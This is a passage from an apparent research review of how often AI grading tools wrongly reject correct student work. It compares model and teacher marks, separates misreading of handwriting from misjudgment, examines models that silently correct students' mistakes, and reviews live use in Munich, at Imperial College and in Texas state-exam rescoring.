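The nearest comparison with teachers is in Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models marked 56 projects by university students, using a rubric worth 100 points, and Alexander compared their totals with those of the teaching assistants. These are the results for three of the newer models:

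| Model | Average difference from the teaching assistants | Average error, ignoring direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of the seven models but still gave 41 points too few. GPT-6 Sol's average error is the same size as its average difference, so it must almost never have marked a project higher than the teaching assistant did.

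These very large gaps are not false rejection rates, because a data science project isn't simply correct or incorrect and the teaching assistants may have been generous. GPT-6 Sol wasn't harsh on every project, since it gave 92% to one written by a language model in another part of the study. The student projects may have met fewer of the rubric's requirements. The models also had no record of whether the students' code ran, but they had one for the model-written projects.

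*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), an October study of university work, found a similar pattern. Three models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.785 to 0.815), but the models differed substantially in how far they tended to mark too high or too low.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), also from October, comes closer to testing false rejection directly. It gives models complete solutions, some of them correct, to problems about the forces in a truss. But every correct solution comes with a message in which the student claims to know that the answer is wrong and asks where the mistake is. Only wrong solutions come with the neutral question, "Is my work correct?" As the paper acknowledges, a model that rejects the correct work may be deferring to the student or may generally tend to doubt correct work. Asking the neutral question about the correct solutions too would separate these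 explanations.

### When the teacher is wrong

Teachers make mistakes too, which affects all these comparisons. Like an error in an answer key, a teacher's marking error can make a checker's correct verdict look like a false rejection. Such errors can considerably distort a low false rejection rate. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 answers correct, but 20 of them contain mistakes. A checker that rejects 3% of the 980 truly correct answers and 18 of the 20 flawed ones will reject about 47. Its measured false rejection rate is 4.7%, although the true rate is 3%.

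Two graders independently marked every script from the first of the two computer science exams, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The average difference ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points across the ten pairs of graders. The best model was only 1.64 points away from the average of the two graders' marks, but Habibullah and colleagues note that this comparison favours the model because averaging cancels some of the graders' errors.

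*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) uses a much larger set of double-marked work. The researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams. Two examiners marked each of the 32,534 answers, most of them typed, and the models had the mark scheme. In maths, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.84 between the two examiners and 0.86 between the best model and the examiners. In the sciences, the figures were 0.69 and 0.74.

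A model can agree with each examiner more closely than the examiners agree with each other if its marks tend to fall between theirs. Such a model marks consistently, but it may not judge an unusual correct answer well. The measure also gives more weight to questions with more marks, so a wrongly rejected one-mark answer hardly affects it. Fox and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected answers that both examiners had accepted, though data like theirs would allow it.

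Some student work has no reliable mark to compare a model's mark with. Yeadon and colleagues had five people mark short physics essays, and the average correlation between two markers' rankings was only 0.05. After seeing sample essays with their marks, the models came within about 3 marks out of 100 of the human average, closer than the human markers were to one another. But the models' rankings still had almost no relation to the human ones, so they had apparently learned what marks essays usually get without learning which essays deserved higher marks.

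Few studies check whether the teacher or the model was right when their marks differ. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) reviewed large disagreements between human graders and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a handwritten Belgian entrance exam in mathematics. They found that some came from clerical slips by the humans, such as ticking the wrong box in the rubric. Some apparent marking errors by a model may therefore be slips by the teacher.

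Measured error rates also depend on which answers people review. In AMMORE, two educators rechecked only the answers that Rori's program had marked wrong or had not treated as answers. They found the 1,186 false rejections this way, but because they didn't recheck accepted answers, finding no false acceptances is weak evidence that there were none. Any wrong answer that the program accepted kept its "correct" label, and if GPT-4 marked it wrong, that would have counted as a false rejection.

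Reviewing only disagreements can also miss errors. If a teacher and a checker both reject a correct answer because the method is unfamiliar, nobody reviews it. Comparisons with a single teacher's marks may therefore miss false rejections of unusual answers, which checkers seem most likely to get wrong.

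## Handwritten work: misread or misjudged

A typed answer reaches the model exactly as entered, but a handwritten one has to be read before it can be judged, and the model can go wrong at either stage. Suppose a student correctly works out the price of the six bags and writes £2.97. If the model reads this as £2.91, it will reject the answer even if it compares that figure correctly with the solution. If it reads everything correctly but objects to the unfamiliar line "49.5", it has misjudged the work. A sharper photograph might prevent the misreading but wouldn't help with the misjudgment.

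To tell misreading from misjudging, researchers compare the model's transcription of the page with one that a person has made or checked. They can also have a model mark the same work from each transcription. Marking mistakes that appear only with the model's transcription come from misreading, and most of those that remain with the other transcription come from misjudging.

Misreading is common. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) reports major errors, such as missing operators and collapsed fractions, in 15 of 100 manually checked transcriptions by a GPT model. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked GPT-4.1 mini's transcriptions of 3,851 calculus quiz answers and rated 12.4% as problematic.

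### Marking from a human transcription

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from 29 students in a university circuits course. For 513 of them, experts checked a model's transcription against the page and corrected it. GPT-5.1 then marked those 513 solutions from the corrected text and from six models' transcriptions, always with the reference solution and a rubric. The last column counts the solutions on which GPT-5.1 and the experts disagreed about whether the student had made any mistake.

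| Source of the transcription | Transcriptions with at least one error | Wrong verdicts out of 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38% | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 74 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62% | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 115 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85% | 128 |

GPT-5.1 gave 54 wrong verdicts when it had the experts' transcriptions, so better reading alone would not have fixed those errors. It gave more than twice as many when it relied on its own transcriptions. A graduate teaching assistant who marked the original pages disagreed with the experts on 84 solutions.

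These counts include both false rejections and false acceptances, so they give only an upper limit on the false rejection rate. About 370 of the 513 solutions were correct. If all 54 wrong verdicts with the human transcription were false rejections, GPT-5.1 would have rejected 15% of the correct solutions. Sun and colleagues say that misreadings mainly cause wrongful deductions, but they don't give a count. If the 60 additional wrong verdicts with GPT-5.1's own transcriptions were all false rejections, misreading would have added 16 percentage points to the rate.

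Most misreadings didn't affect the marking. Only 8% of Gemini 3's reading errors and 18% of Claude's led to a marking error. Misread symbols were usually more harmful than misread diagrams. For example, reading −15 as −5 makes a correct equation look wrong.

The error counts may favour Gemini. The experts started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcriptions, and the same model later searched the other transcriptions for differences. The experts checked that search on 186 transcriptions by GPT-5.1, Claude and Qwen, but on none by Gemini.

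### Photographs from two courses

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026), the models read and judged each photograph of handwritten work in a single call. The photographs came from two courses at a large American university, a numerical methods course with 440 students and an introductory dynamics course with 245. The numerical methods students worked in groups of three on an extra-credit exercise, while the dynamics students answered questions in supervised exams. Each model had the question and the instructor's rubric, and could also be given a reference solution.

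The instructors, who were among the researchers, marked every submission. The table compares their decisions with the models' on each rubric item. "Added" means the model ticked an item the instructor hadn't, and "missed" means the reverse. Both are shares of all rubric items. The last column is the share of disagreements that the researchers attributed to misreading. They attributed the rest to misapplying the rubric.

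| Question (submissions) | Model | Accuracy | Added | Missed | Due to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and residual (55) | GPT-5 mini | 95% | 4% | 1% | 73% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 3% | 1% | 92% |
| Markov process (69) | GPT-5 mini | 98% | 1% | 1% | 70% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Hessian matrix (122) | GPT-5 mini | 97% | 2% | 1% | 100% |
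| | GPT-5.1 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 86% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Vector projection (242) | GPT-5 mini | 89% | 7% | 4% | 79% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 81% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 9% | 2% | 71% |
| Rigid-body motion (112) | GPT-5 mini | 92% | 4% | 4% | 78% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 76% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 4% | 3% | 75% |

The paper reports that 87% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from misreading. That is close to the plain average of the paper's five percentages, but most of the errors were in the dynamics course, where misreading made up a smaller share. Weighting each question by its number of disagreements gives about 75%. Misreading is still the main cause, but misapplied rubrics account for about twice the share implied by the 87% figure.

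The "missed" column understates how often students with correct work would lose marks. Its denominator includes items that the student hadn't earned, and a fully correct answer keeps full marks only if the model ticks every item. On the vector projection question, for example, Gemini missed 2% of the items, or about 24. If each miss was on a different student's work, 10% of the submissions were affected. However, at least one rubric had an item that gave no credit, for a blurry photograph.

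GPT-5.1's 12% on the first question is the clearest case of misjudgment. Students had to calculate the error and the residual for an iterative method, which approaches a solution through repeated approximation. The question didn't specify the order of subtraction, so a vector and its negative were both correct, and the rubric explicitly accepted either. The other two models consistently accepted the version with reversed signs, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected it. It missed about 40 of the 330 rubric items, and most of its disagreements with the instructors came from misapplying the rubric. A checker may therefore reject a correct alternative even when the rubric includes it.

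Some models also rejected rounded decimals when the reference had exact fractions, as checkers sometimes do with typed answers. The models made arithmetic mistakes when checking whether the two were equivalent.

Blurred and rotated photographs caused many of the misreadings. Models left out or garbled parts of the work, and sometimes produced text that resembled the reference solution but wasn't on the page. In one case, Gemini misread a sideways photograph and reported a correct final answer that the student hadn't written. The tendency to produce such text may partly explain why Gemini added about 2.5 times as many items as it missed.

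Levine and colleagues classified the errors by reading what each model wrote about the student's work. This can identify individual false rejections and suggest a cause, but it's less reliable than marking from a human transcription. In a single call, the model already has the rubric when it describes the page, so what looks like a misreading could result from an expectation about the answer.

### Pupils' drawings

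Children's maths work often includes number lines, arrays and shaded shapes, which are harder to transcribe than equations. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of American school pupils' work. Teachers had described each image and answered questions about it, such as how many squares the pupil had drawn or whether the decimal point was in the right place. Each model received the problem and the pupil's response, and answered the same questions.

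Questions about correctness and errors were the hardest for the models. About half of these asked whether a specific part of the work was right, and some models scored close to 50% on them, which is what guessing would give. Some models tended to report errors in correct work and others to overlook real ones, with no consistent pattern by developer or version. A school therefore can't assume that a new version of its checker will be just as strict as the old one.

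The researchers added the teachers' descriptions to the prompt to find out how much of the difficulty came from reading. They left out 262 images whose descriptions revealed whether the work was correct. With the descriptions, the models did better on the correctness questions, but still worse than they did on other kinds of questions without descriptions. This suggests that they also had trouble judging the work. But a one-paragraph description can omit the detail that matters, so some of the remaining errors may come from reading.

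The yes-or-no questions about correct work test false rejection directly. But each covers only part of an answer, and the models had no reference solution, so the results don't give a false rejection rate for a checker that has the solution.

The models described correct work more accurately than work with errors. When the researchers compared responses to the same problem, the gap was 6 to 10 percentage points. It remained after a researcher neatly redrew 336 of the images, so messy handwriting wasn't the main reason. For the four models the researchers examined, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of incorrect work matched what most pupils with correct answers had done. For example, one pupil drew 12 squares for cups of red paint, and a model answered that there were 9, the number that pupils with correct answers had drawn.

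### Silently repairing a mistake

When a model transcribes what a student should have written, the mistake disappears and the checker accepts a wrong answer, which is the opposite of a false rejection. Yu and colleagues give the example of a calculus student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1 mini transcribed the page three times, and the third transcription read 3 + 2 = 5. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) also lists correcting the writer's mistakes and inventing intermediate steps among the recurring errors of models that transcribe handwriting.

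A corrected digit could also be an ordinary misreading that happens to give the right answer. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, tested this by assembling false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from people's recorded handwriting. A model that writes 333 instead of 533 has repaired the equation. The researchers measured how often each model confused one digit with another when the arithmetic gave no clue, and calculated how many repairs those confusions would produce by chance.

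Nine of ten open-weight models made far more repairs than chance would explain, typically about ten times as many. Depending on the model, repairs made up 0.9% to 8.0% of the readings of false equations. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 repairs (1.2%), compared with 1.6 repairs expected from its ordinary confusions. GPT-6 Luna made 31 (3.4%), compared with 4.0 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, too few to rule out chance under the study's criterion.

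The models could often read the digit they changed. In half of the repairs by the ten open-weight models, the model had read the changed digits correctly every time when shown only the digits, without the operator or equals sign. The models also copied typed versions of the same false equations almost perfectly. The repair therefore seems to happen mainly while the model is writing out an equation from an image.

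If a fifth of students' answers were wrong, the open-weight models' repairs would cause 2 to 16 false acceptances per 1,000 answers. The risk may be greater with full pages. On 232 handwritten solutions with planted mistakes from *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025), the models replaced the wrong value with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama couldn't calculate how many of these replacements to expect by chance.

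A model that is prevented from correcting mistakes as it reads handwriting may reject more correct answers, because the context that leads it to correct a mistake also helps it read untidy work. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a student left out the brackets in (2/3)ⁿ on one line. GPT-4.1 mini added them, and the student got the right score. Mathpix, a commercial program that reads handwritten maths more literally, made several errors on the same page, and the student lost a point as a result.

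Kawakatsu and Ishiyama measured this trade-off. When they cut out each symbol and had the models read it alone, repairs fell sharply, but the share of true equations transcribed exactly also fell, by 24 to 85 percentage points. Telling the models to copy exactly what was written, even if it was wrong, did much less harm to accuracy. This instruction reduced repairs for all ten open-weight models, though six still made clearly more repairs than expected, and two lost over 5 percentage points of accuracy on true equations.

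Telling a model not to correct errors has had mixed effects. In Yu and colleagues' course, fewer than 2% of samples still contained unwanted corrections after the researchers added this instruction. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), which used ordinary documents instead of maths, a similar instruction reduced the extra errors on altered text by roughly 30% to 50%, but one model's error rate on unaltered text rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. A school that adds such an instruction should test it on correct work as well as on mistakes.

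### Reading and judging in one call

A checker that marks from a transcription can't recover anything the transcription left out. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model read the final-answer box separately from the working. The box gave little context for an unclear symbol, so the model sometimes misread a correct answer even when it had transcribed the working perfectly. In their rubric, they told the checker to overlook small discrepancies in the box when the working supported the right value.

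Newer systems often send the image directly to the model that does the marking. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compared three generations of software on the same 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich. The two older systems first turned the pages into text, including written descriptions of the diagrams. The newest gave GPT-6 Astra the whole scanned exam with the worked solutions and the rubric. On a question that required a diagram, the teaching assistants' marks explained 0.3% of the variation in the model's marks ($R^2$) in the 2024 study, 8% in the 2025 study and 80% with GPT-6 Astra. For the whole exam, they explained 94% of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's marks.

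Skipping the transcription probably helped, since a written description can easily leave out how the lines in a diagram connect. But the model and the rubric also changed, and Kortemeyer doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) also found that models marked handwriting more accurately from the image than from a transcription.

For the 1,752 scripts from the Belgian entrance exam, Schaus and Ronval also used a single call for each question. They instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to accept valid alternative methods and ignore crossed-out work. Its marks correlated with the human marks at 0.92 to 0.97 in the four subjects.

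None of these results is a false rejection rate. GPT-6 Astra's totals, out of 69.5, averaged nearly 2 points higher than the teaching assistants', so extra marks elsewhere outweighed any it wrongly withheld. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* comes closer, because it reports results for fully correct solutions separately. All the models it tested had almost no error on these solutions, so they rarely withheld marks. But their errors on imperfect solutions were much larger, so they may simply have been lenient.

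A single call also makes mistakes harder to trace. With a separate transcription, a teacher can check whether the model read the page correctly before it judged the work. A teacher can ask a single-call checker to include a transcription in its reply, but the transcription may not match what the model read. When the open-weight models in *DiploMat* gave both a single digit and the whole equation in one reply, the two sometimes didn't match. One model reported the written digit correctly and then changed it in the equation in up to 13.7% of replies.

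### Sending doubtful scans to a person

Sun and colleagues propose having people mark only the solutions whose transcription is in doubt. They listed typical reading errors from the 513 solutions with corrected transcriptions, then tested the procedure on the other 821. GPT-5.1 marked these once, then rechecked only those that had lost points, looking for likely misreadings. When it could not distinguish a misreading from a student's mistake, a teaching assistant marked the solution. GPT-5.1 marked the others again, ignoring anything it had flagged as a misreading.

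When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions, 3.3% of them, or about 27 of the 821, went to the teaching assistant. The share on which the system's deductions exactly matched the experts' rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. When GPT-5.1 read them, the teaching assistant marked 4.4%, and the share of exact matches rose from 66.9% to 75.8%.

Like marking rejected answers a second time, this recheck covers all the false rejections but may also let a real mistake through. That happens here if the model wrongly flags the mistake as a misreading. The recheck can't find silently repaired mistakes, since those have already passed. The 3.3% doesn't include the work of correcting 513 transcriptions to build the list of errors. Even with the recheck, about a quarter of the solutions didn't get exactly the deductions the experts gave.

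GPT-6 Astra referred far more work to people on the thermodynamics exam. It flagged parts with illegible writing, conflicting final answers or unclear rubric rules, and these parts contained 37% of the marking decisions. For the remaining work, $R^2$ rose from 94% to 98%. The two referral rates aren't directly comparable, because Kortemeyer set aside a whole part if the model flagged any concern about it, and the model could also flag work that had received full credit.

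Repeated marking is a poor way to find misreadings if every run uses the same transcription. In the 2024 thermodynamics study, a transcription error could produce nearly identical wrong scores in all ten runs, which made the scores look reliable. Transcribing the page again for each run would be a better test, although a model may repeat the same misreading.

Yu and colleagues used simpler rules. They flagged a response for review if its final answer was correct but it hadn't received full credit, or if only one of three runs gave it full credit. The first rule directly targets false rejections, but it fails if the model misreads the final answer.

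Students can also catch some misreadings before marking starts. Levine and colleagues let students preview and crop their photographs, and suggest showing them the transcription too. A student would probably notice that the model had misread 2.97 as 2.91, but would be much less likely to notice, or report, that it had corrected one of their mistakes.

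## Records from classes that used a checker

Most of the results so far come from researchers who ran a checker on student work they had already collected. In a live class, the outcome also depends on how the lecturer wrote the solutions, what the software sent to the model, and whether anyone disputed a verdict. Records of live use can show these influences, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a checker rejects correct answers, because the people who kept them were usually counting something else.

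### A mock exam in Munich

The most detailed record comes from an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. In January 2024, 70 of the roughly 300 students took the previous year's exam as practice on StudyLabs, an online platform, and received feedback from GPT-4. For each answer, the platform gave the model the task, the lecturers' solution and the scoring guidelines. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch report the results in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* They left the platform's standard prompt unchanged, as most lecturers probably would.

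One of the researchers, who also marks the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback on the 38 tasks and flagged anything that could mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second researcher then checked the flagged pieces. They found at least one error in 167 pieces of feedback (7%), or about 2.4 faulty pieces per student. Of these, 137 were on incorrect answers and 30 on correct ones.

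Thirty errors on 1,151 correct answers is 2.6%. This figure counts any error in the feedback, so it could include answers that GPT-4 accepted and then explained badly, and it isn't the false rejection rate. The paper doesn't say who decided which answers were correct. A companion paper, *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025), states that GPT-4 produced the grades as well as the feedback. If the researchers sorted the answers by those grades, a correct answer that GPT-4 rejected would be in the "incorrect" group, and the 30 errors would include few false rejections or none.

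The published counts allow only a wide range. At least ten students had a correct answer rejected, which is about 0.9% of the correct answers. At the other extreme, all 137 errors on "incorrect" answers could be false rejections, which would make the rate 10.6%. The paper's list of common errors suggests that the true figure is well below that, because many of them were faults in the explanation:

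| Task | Errors | What went wrong | Correct answers rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3f | 34 | GPT-4 used a table from an earlier part | Probably some |
| 7h | 30 | It treated a yes-or-no variable as a number | Unclear |
| 6b | 14 | It showed one formula and explained another | Apparently not |
| 7a | 10 | It treated euros and cents as different answers | Yes |
| 3c and 3d | 8 | It confused two types of data | Apparently not |
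| 1e | 6 | It described a correlation measure misleadingly | Apparently not |

If all 34 errors on task 3f were false rejections, they and the ten on task 7a would bring the rate to about 3.7%, not counting any false rejections among the less common errors.

The course ran a second mock exam a year later with 25 students. Ippisch and colleagues analysed which kinds of feedback those students received, such as explanations or study advice, but not whether the feedback was right.

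### Why the lecturers' solutions did not prevent the errors

Task 7a asked students to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021 linking household income to holiday spending. Ten students correctly wrote that for each additional euro of income, people spend 0.3021 euro more on holidays. According to Herklotz and colleagues, GPT-4 called this incorrect and gave the answer as 30 cents. The lecturers' solution also had "30 cents", but neither the task nor the solution specified a unit. This seems to be an ordinary case of a checker rejecting an equivalent answer because it is written differently from the reference.

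But in the one example that the paper prints, GPT-4 rejects the student's "30 cent" and gives the coefficient's meaning as 0.3021 euro. If the translation is accurate, this student used the same form as the lecturers, so the wording of the solution can't fully explain the error. A note that both forms were acceptable might have helped in either case.

In several other cases, GPT-4 ignored a value that the exam had provided and treated answers based on it as wrong. Some tasks built on the result of an earlier one, and the exam gave a substitute value for students who hadn't managed the earlier step. Suppose part (a) asks for a mean, which is 12, and part (b) says that anyone without an answer may use 10. If the lecturers' solution to part (b) starts from 12, a student who starts from 10 can do everything right and still reach a different number. To judge that answer, the checker has to redo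 the calculation from 10, and a solution with only one final number doesn't prompt it to.

This resembles the follow-through marks that exam boards give for correct working after a mistake, except that these students hadn't made a mistake in the task GPT-4 was marking.

The errors on task 3f had a different cause. Students had to find two quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the data lie. Part 3e had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 used the figures from the beginning of task 3. In the printed example, it told a student that the calculation was basically correct but they had apparently used the wrong table, and then quoted the old figures.

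The lecturers' solution presumably had the right quartiles, so GPT-4 only needed to compare two numbers. Instead, it seems to have tried to check the calculation, as in the experiments where a model's own answer conflicted with the reference. The platform may also have contributed by sending the introduction to task 3 and the wording of 3f without the table from 3e, in which case GPT-4 never saw the right data. The paper doesn't investigate this.

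Task 7h shows that a model can have the right final answer and still explain it wrongly. The students had to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and from a variable that was 1 if the household had children and 0 if it didn't. For a household with an income of 2,700 euros and two children, GPT-4 printed this calculation:

$$259.02195 + 0.27891 \cdot 2700 - 66.71902 \cdot 2 = 945.3599$$

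The left side equals 878.64, not the 945.36 on the right. The correct result is 945.36, which comes from subtracting 66.71902 only once, because the variable can't exceed 1. GPT-4 most likely copied the result from the lecturers' solution and attached its own mistaken calculation. A student who had 945.36 could therefore receive a wrong explanation along with the right verdict.

Something similar happened on task 6b, where students calculated chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two categories are related. The lecturers had recommended the shorter of two valid formulas. GPT-4 displayed that formula from their solution but explained the longer one. Both cases suggest that GPT-4 used parts of the solution without following its reasoning, though neither is necessarily a false rejection.

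### A few tasks caused most of the errors

Thirteen of the 38 tasks had no errors, and most of the others had between one and five. Tasks 3f and 7h together had at least 64 of the 167 errors, or 38%, and the four worst tasks had more than half. On task 3f, about half of all the feedback was wrong. (The paper's counts of tasks by number of errors add up to 40 instead of 38, but this hardly changes the picture.)

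This is what one would expect if the errors come from the materials, because a missing rule about units or a table in an unexpected place affects everyone who attempts the task. The worst tasks had little else in common. They covered different topics and types of question, so a lecturer would have had trouble guessing from the subject alone which would go wrong.

A small check can easily miss errors that cluster in a few tasks. A lecturer who read every student's feedback on five of the 38 tasks, picked at random, would have had a 75% chance of missing both of the worst tasks. Reading 50 random pieces of feedback would, on average, have turned up less than one of the 34 errors on task 3f. An error rate estimated from answers like these also has to account for the clustering, because 70 answers to one task provide less information than 70 answers to different tasks.

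The errors should also be easier to fix than you would expect from the total. A lecturer who noticed the problem with euros and cents after two or three students could have prevented the rest by changing one line of the solution. Nobody had that chance in Munich, because the whole class took the exam in one session and most students asked for feedback only at the end.

### A proof tutor at Imperial College London

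Imperial College London has used a language model to comment on students' proofs, which leave far more room for valid alternatives. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*. They connected a version of it to Lambda Feedback, the college's online homework platform, where students could submit answers to questions set in their course.

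For Imperial's live version, OpenAI's o1-mini generated the reference solutions in advance, and the team left them unedited to keep the setup simple. According to Gohr and colleagues, having a solution ready improved the feedback. But an unedited solution may be wrong, and the checker then uses the same faulty reference for every student who attempts the question.

The main practical difficulty was giving the model an account of what the students had learned. Whether a proof is complete depends on which results the course lets students assume, and a general model doesn't have this information. The team added it to each question as needed, so the model received a different question from the one on the student's screen, and lecturers could see the difference only by opening the settings. The platform also stored questions and solutions separately, which made it easy to set up a question wrongly.

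Students also had problems unrelated to the verdicts. They had to type their proofs, and many didn't know LaTeX, the usual system for typing mathematics. Spending limits were too low at first, which caused short outages.

All the paper's measurements come from 65 solutions that three of its student co-authors wrote, so they don't show how often the live tool rejected correct proofs. The closest thing to a false rejection test used exemplary solutions from a first-year course, which should all have been correct. OpenAI's o4-mini criticised several of them, mostly because it lacked context, such as whether a proof could use an earlier lemma or how the course numbered its axioms. Only one objection was clearly unhelpful, and it depended on treating infinity as a number.

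Some of the criticism was justified. Two of the exemplary solutions proved the wrong statement, one used a substitution that didn't lead to the required result, and one had a computational mistake. Even solutions prepared for a university course can contain small mistakes, and a checker that uses such solutions as its answer key may reject correct work.

The team also tried correct proofs that differed from the expected one. One question asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The submitted proof was short:

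- Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6.
- There are infinitely many primes, so at least one of these two groups is infinite.
- If it's the first group, add 5 to each prime in it. If it's the second, add 7. Every sum is a multiple of 6.

For this test, each model first wrote its own mark scheme. GPT-4.1 reported "significant logical gaps" in the proof and, following its mark scheme, suggested using the infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3. The only such prime is 3 itself, because every number of that form is divisible by 3. The mark scheme from o4-mini used a much more advanced theorem, but o4-mini still accepted the simple proof and praised it. GPT-5 also accepted the proof.

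The newer models did worse on a harder question about how much of a secret key an eavesdropper could recover. All three rejected a solution that used a sound method, partly because the method wasn't the one in their mark schemes. One model rejected it despite describing the reasoning as careful. These are single examples, but they are a reason to have someone read machine-written reference solutions before students see the results. A mathematician would easily have caught the error in GPT-4.1's mark scheme for the prime question.

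### Rescoring in state exams

State exams produce much larger records, because schools can ask for a second marking. The largest recent case is in Texas, where the state has used automated scoring since December 2023 for longer written answers in STAAR, its school tests. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state collected 3,000 responses that people had scored twice, and the engine learned from these to give the scores a person would have given. It isn't a chatbot with a reference solution, and a state official quoted in the Gatesville Messenger said that it is not generative AI. The Texas figures therefore don't measure how often language models reject correct answers, but they do show how an appeals process can mislead.

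Schools made 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests in spring 2024 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores. The 23-fold increase in requests doesn't measure how much the engine's accuracy changed, because districts had also become more aware of the process, according to the director of a school accountability centre. Requests roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026 while the number of raised scores doubled, so the share of successful requests fell from about 31% to 21%.

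The engine had given 58% of the scores that were later raised. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine alone scored 72% of the 9.7 million reading responses that spring, and a person scored the other 28%. If the shares were similar in 2026, a score given by a person was nearly twice as likely to be raised as one given by the engine.

That comparison isn't entirely fair to the human markers. The engine sends them the responses it is least confident about, and schools choose which scores to contest. Two people may also disagree without either having made a mistake. When two experts at Imperial marked the same 65 proofs from 0 to 5, they gave the same mark to only 32%. If schools mostly contest scores that look low, a second marker will raise some of them just because the first marker happened to be strict.

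The overall share of changed scores is also hard to interpret. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading responses, but this figure treats every uncontested score as correct. Among contested scores, about one in five rose. The share of all responses scored too low could lie between these two figures or outside them.

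*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's MCAS tests. That is 0.2% of the essays, or one or two students in each affected district. A teacher noticed the problem. The system may not have been a large language model, although the headline calls it AI. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) had been discussing automated essay scoring since May 2018, years before schools had access to chatbots. Because the fault was temporary, the wrong scores are also weak evidence of how well the system judged essays when it was working.

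### What complaints leave out

Records of complaints don't include students who accept a wrong verdict. In Munich, students could reply to each piece of feedback, but they very rarely did. In the end-of-term survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful, although the average participant had received two or three pieces with errors. Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to notice that 0.30 euro and 30 cents are the same, but they worry about students who were already unsure of their answer. Experiments on learners, discussed next, have tested whether students notice such mistakes.

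The number or share of complaints upheld doesn't reveal the false rejection rate either. The invented checker from the beginning, which has a false rejection rate of 5%, wrongly rejected 40 correct answers and rightly rejected 180 wrong ones. If students complain about one in ten rejections of each kind, the teacher receives 22 complaints and upholds 4, or 18%. If students usually know when they are right, they might complain about half of the 40 wrongful rejections but only one in twenty of the other 180. The teacher then receives 29 complaints and upholds 20, or 69%.

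Reviewing answers that nobody has complained about avoids this problem, but the choice of answers still matters. In the Munich study, the first reader checked all the feedback and the second saw only what the first had flagged, so any error the first reader missed stayed hidden. The Rori reviewers did not recheck answers that the program had accepted.

Texas also has a better check than its appeals. Human markers score a random sample of about 10% of responses, including those nobody has questioned, without seeing the engine's score. The engine met all of the state's criteria on this sample in spring 2024. Those criteria measure overall agreement and the difference between average scores, so the engine could meet them and still consistently mark a small group of good answers too low. The report also describes the methods of Cambium Assessment, the company that makes the engine, and is not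 an independent audit.

In Texas, a separate review catches scoring errors that could otherwise go unnoticed. Every year, experts check the scoring of answers that consist of a number, a word or a short phrase. In 2026, they gave additional credit to about 27,200 students, or 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams they reviewed (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*). The state raised about half as many scores after 64,489 requests. The automated engine hadn't scored any of the answers in the experts' review, and the state did not explain how they were first marked. The list of accepted answers may have been too short, which is a long-standing reason that simple rule-based checkers reject correct work.

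## Studies of what a wrong rejection does to a learner

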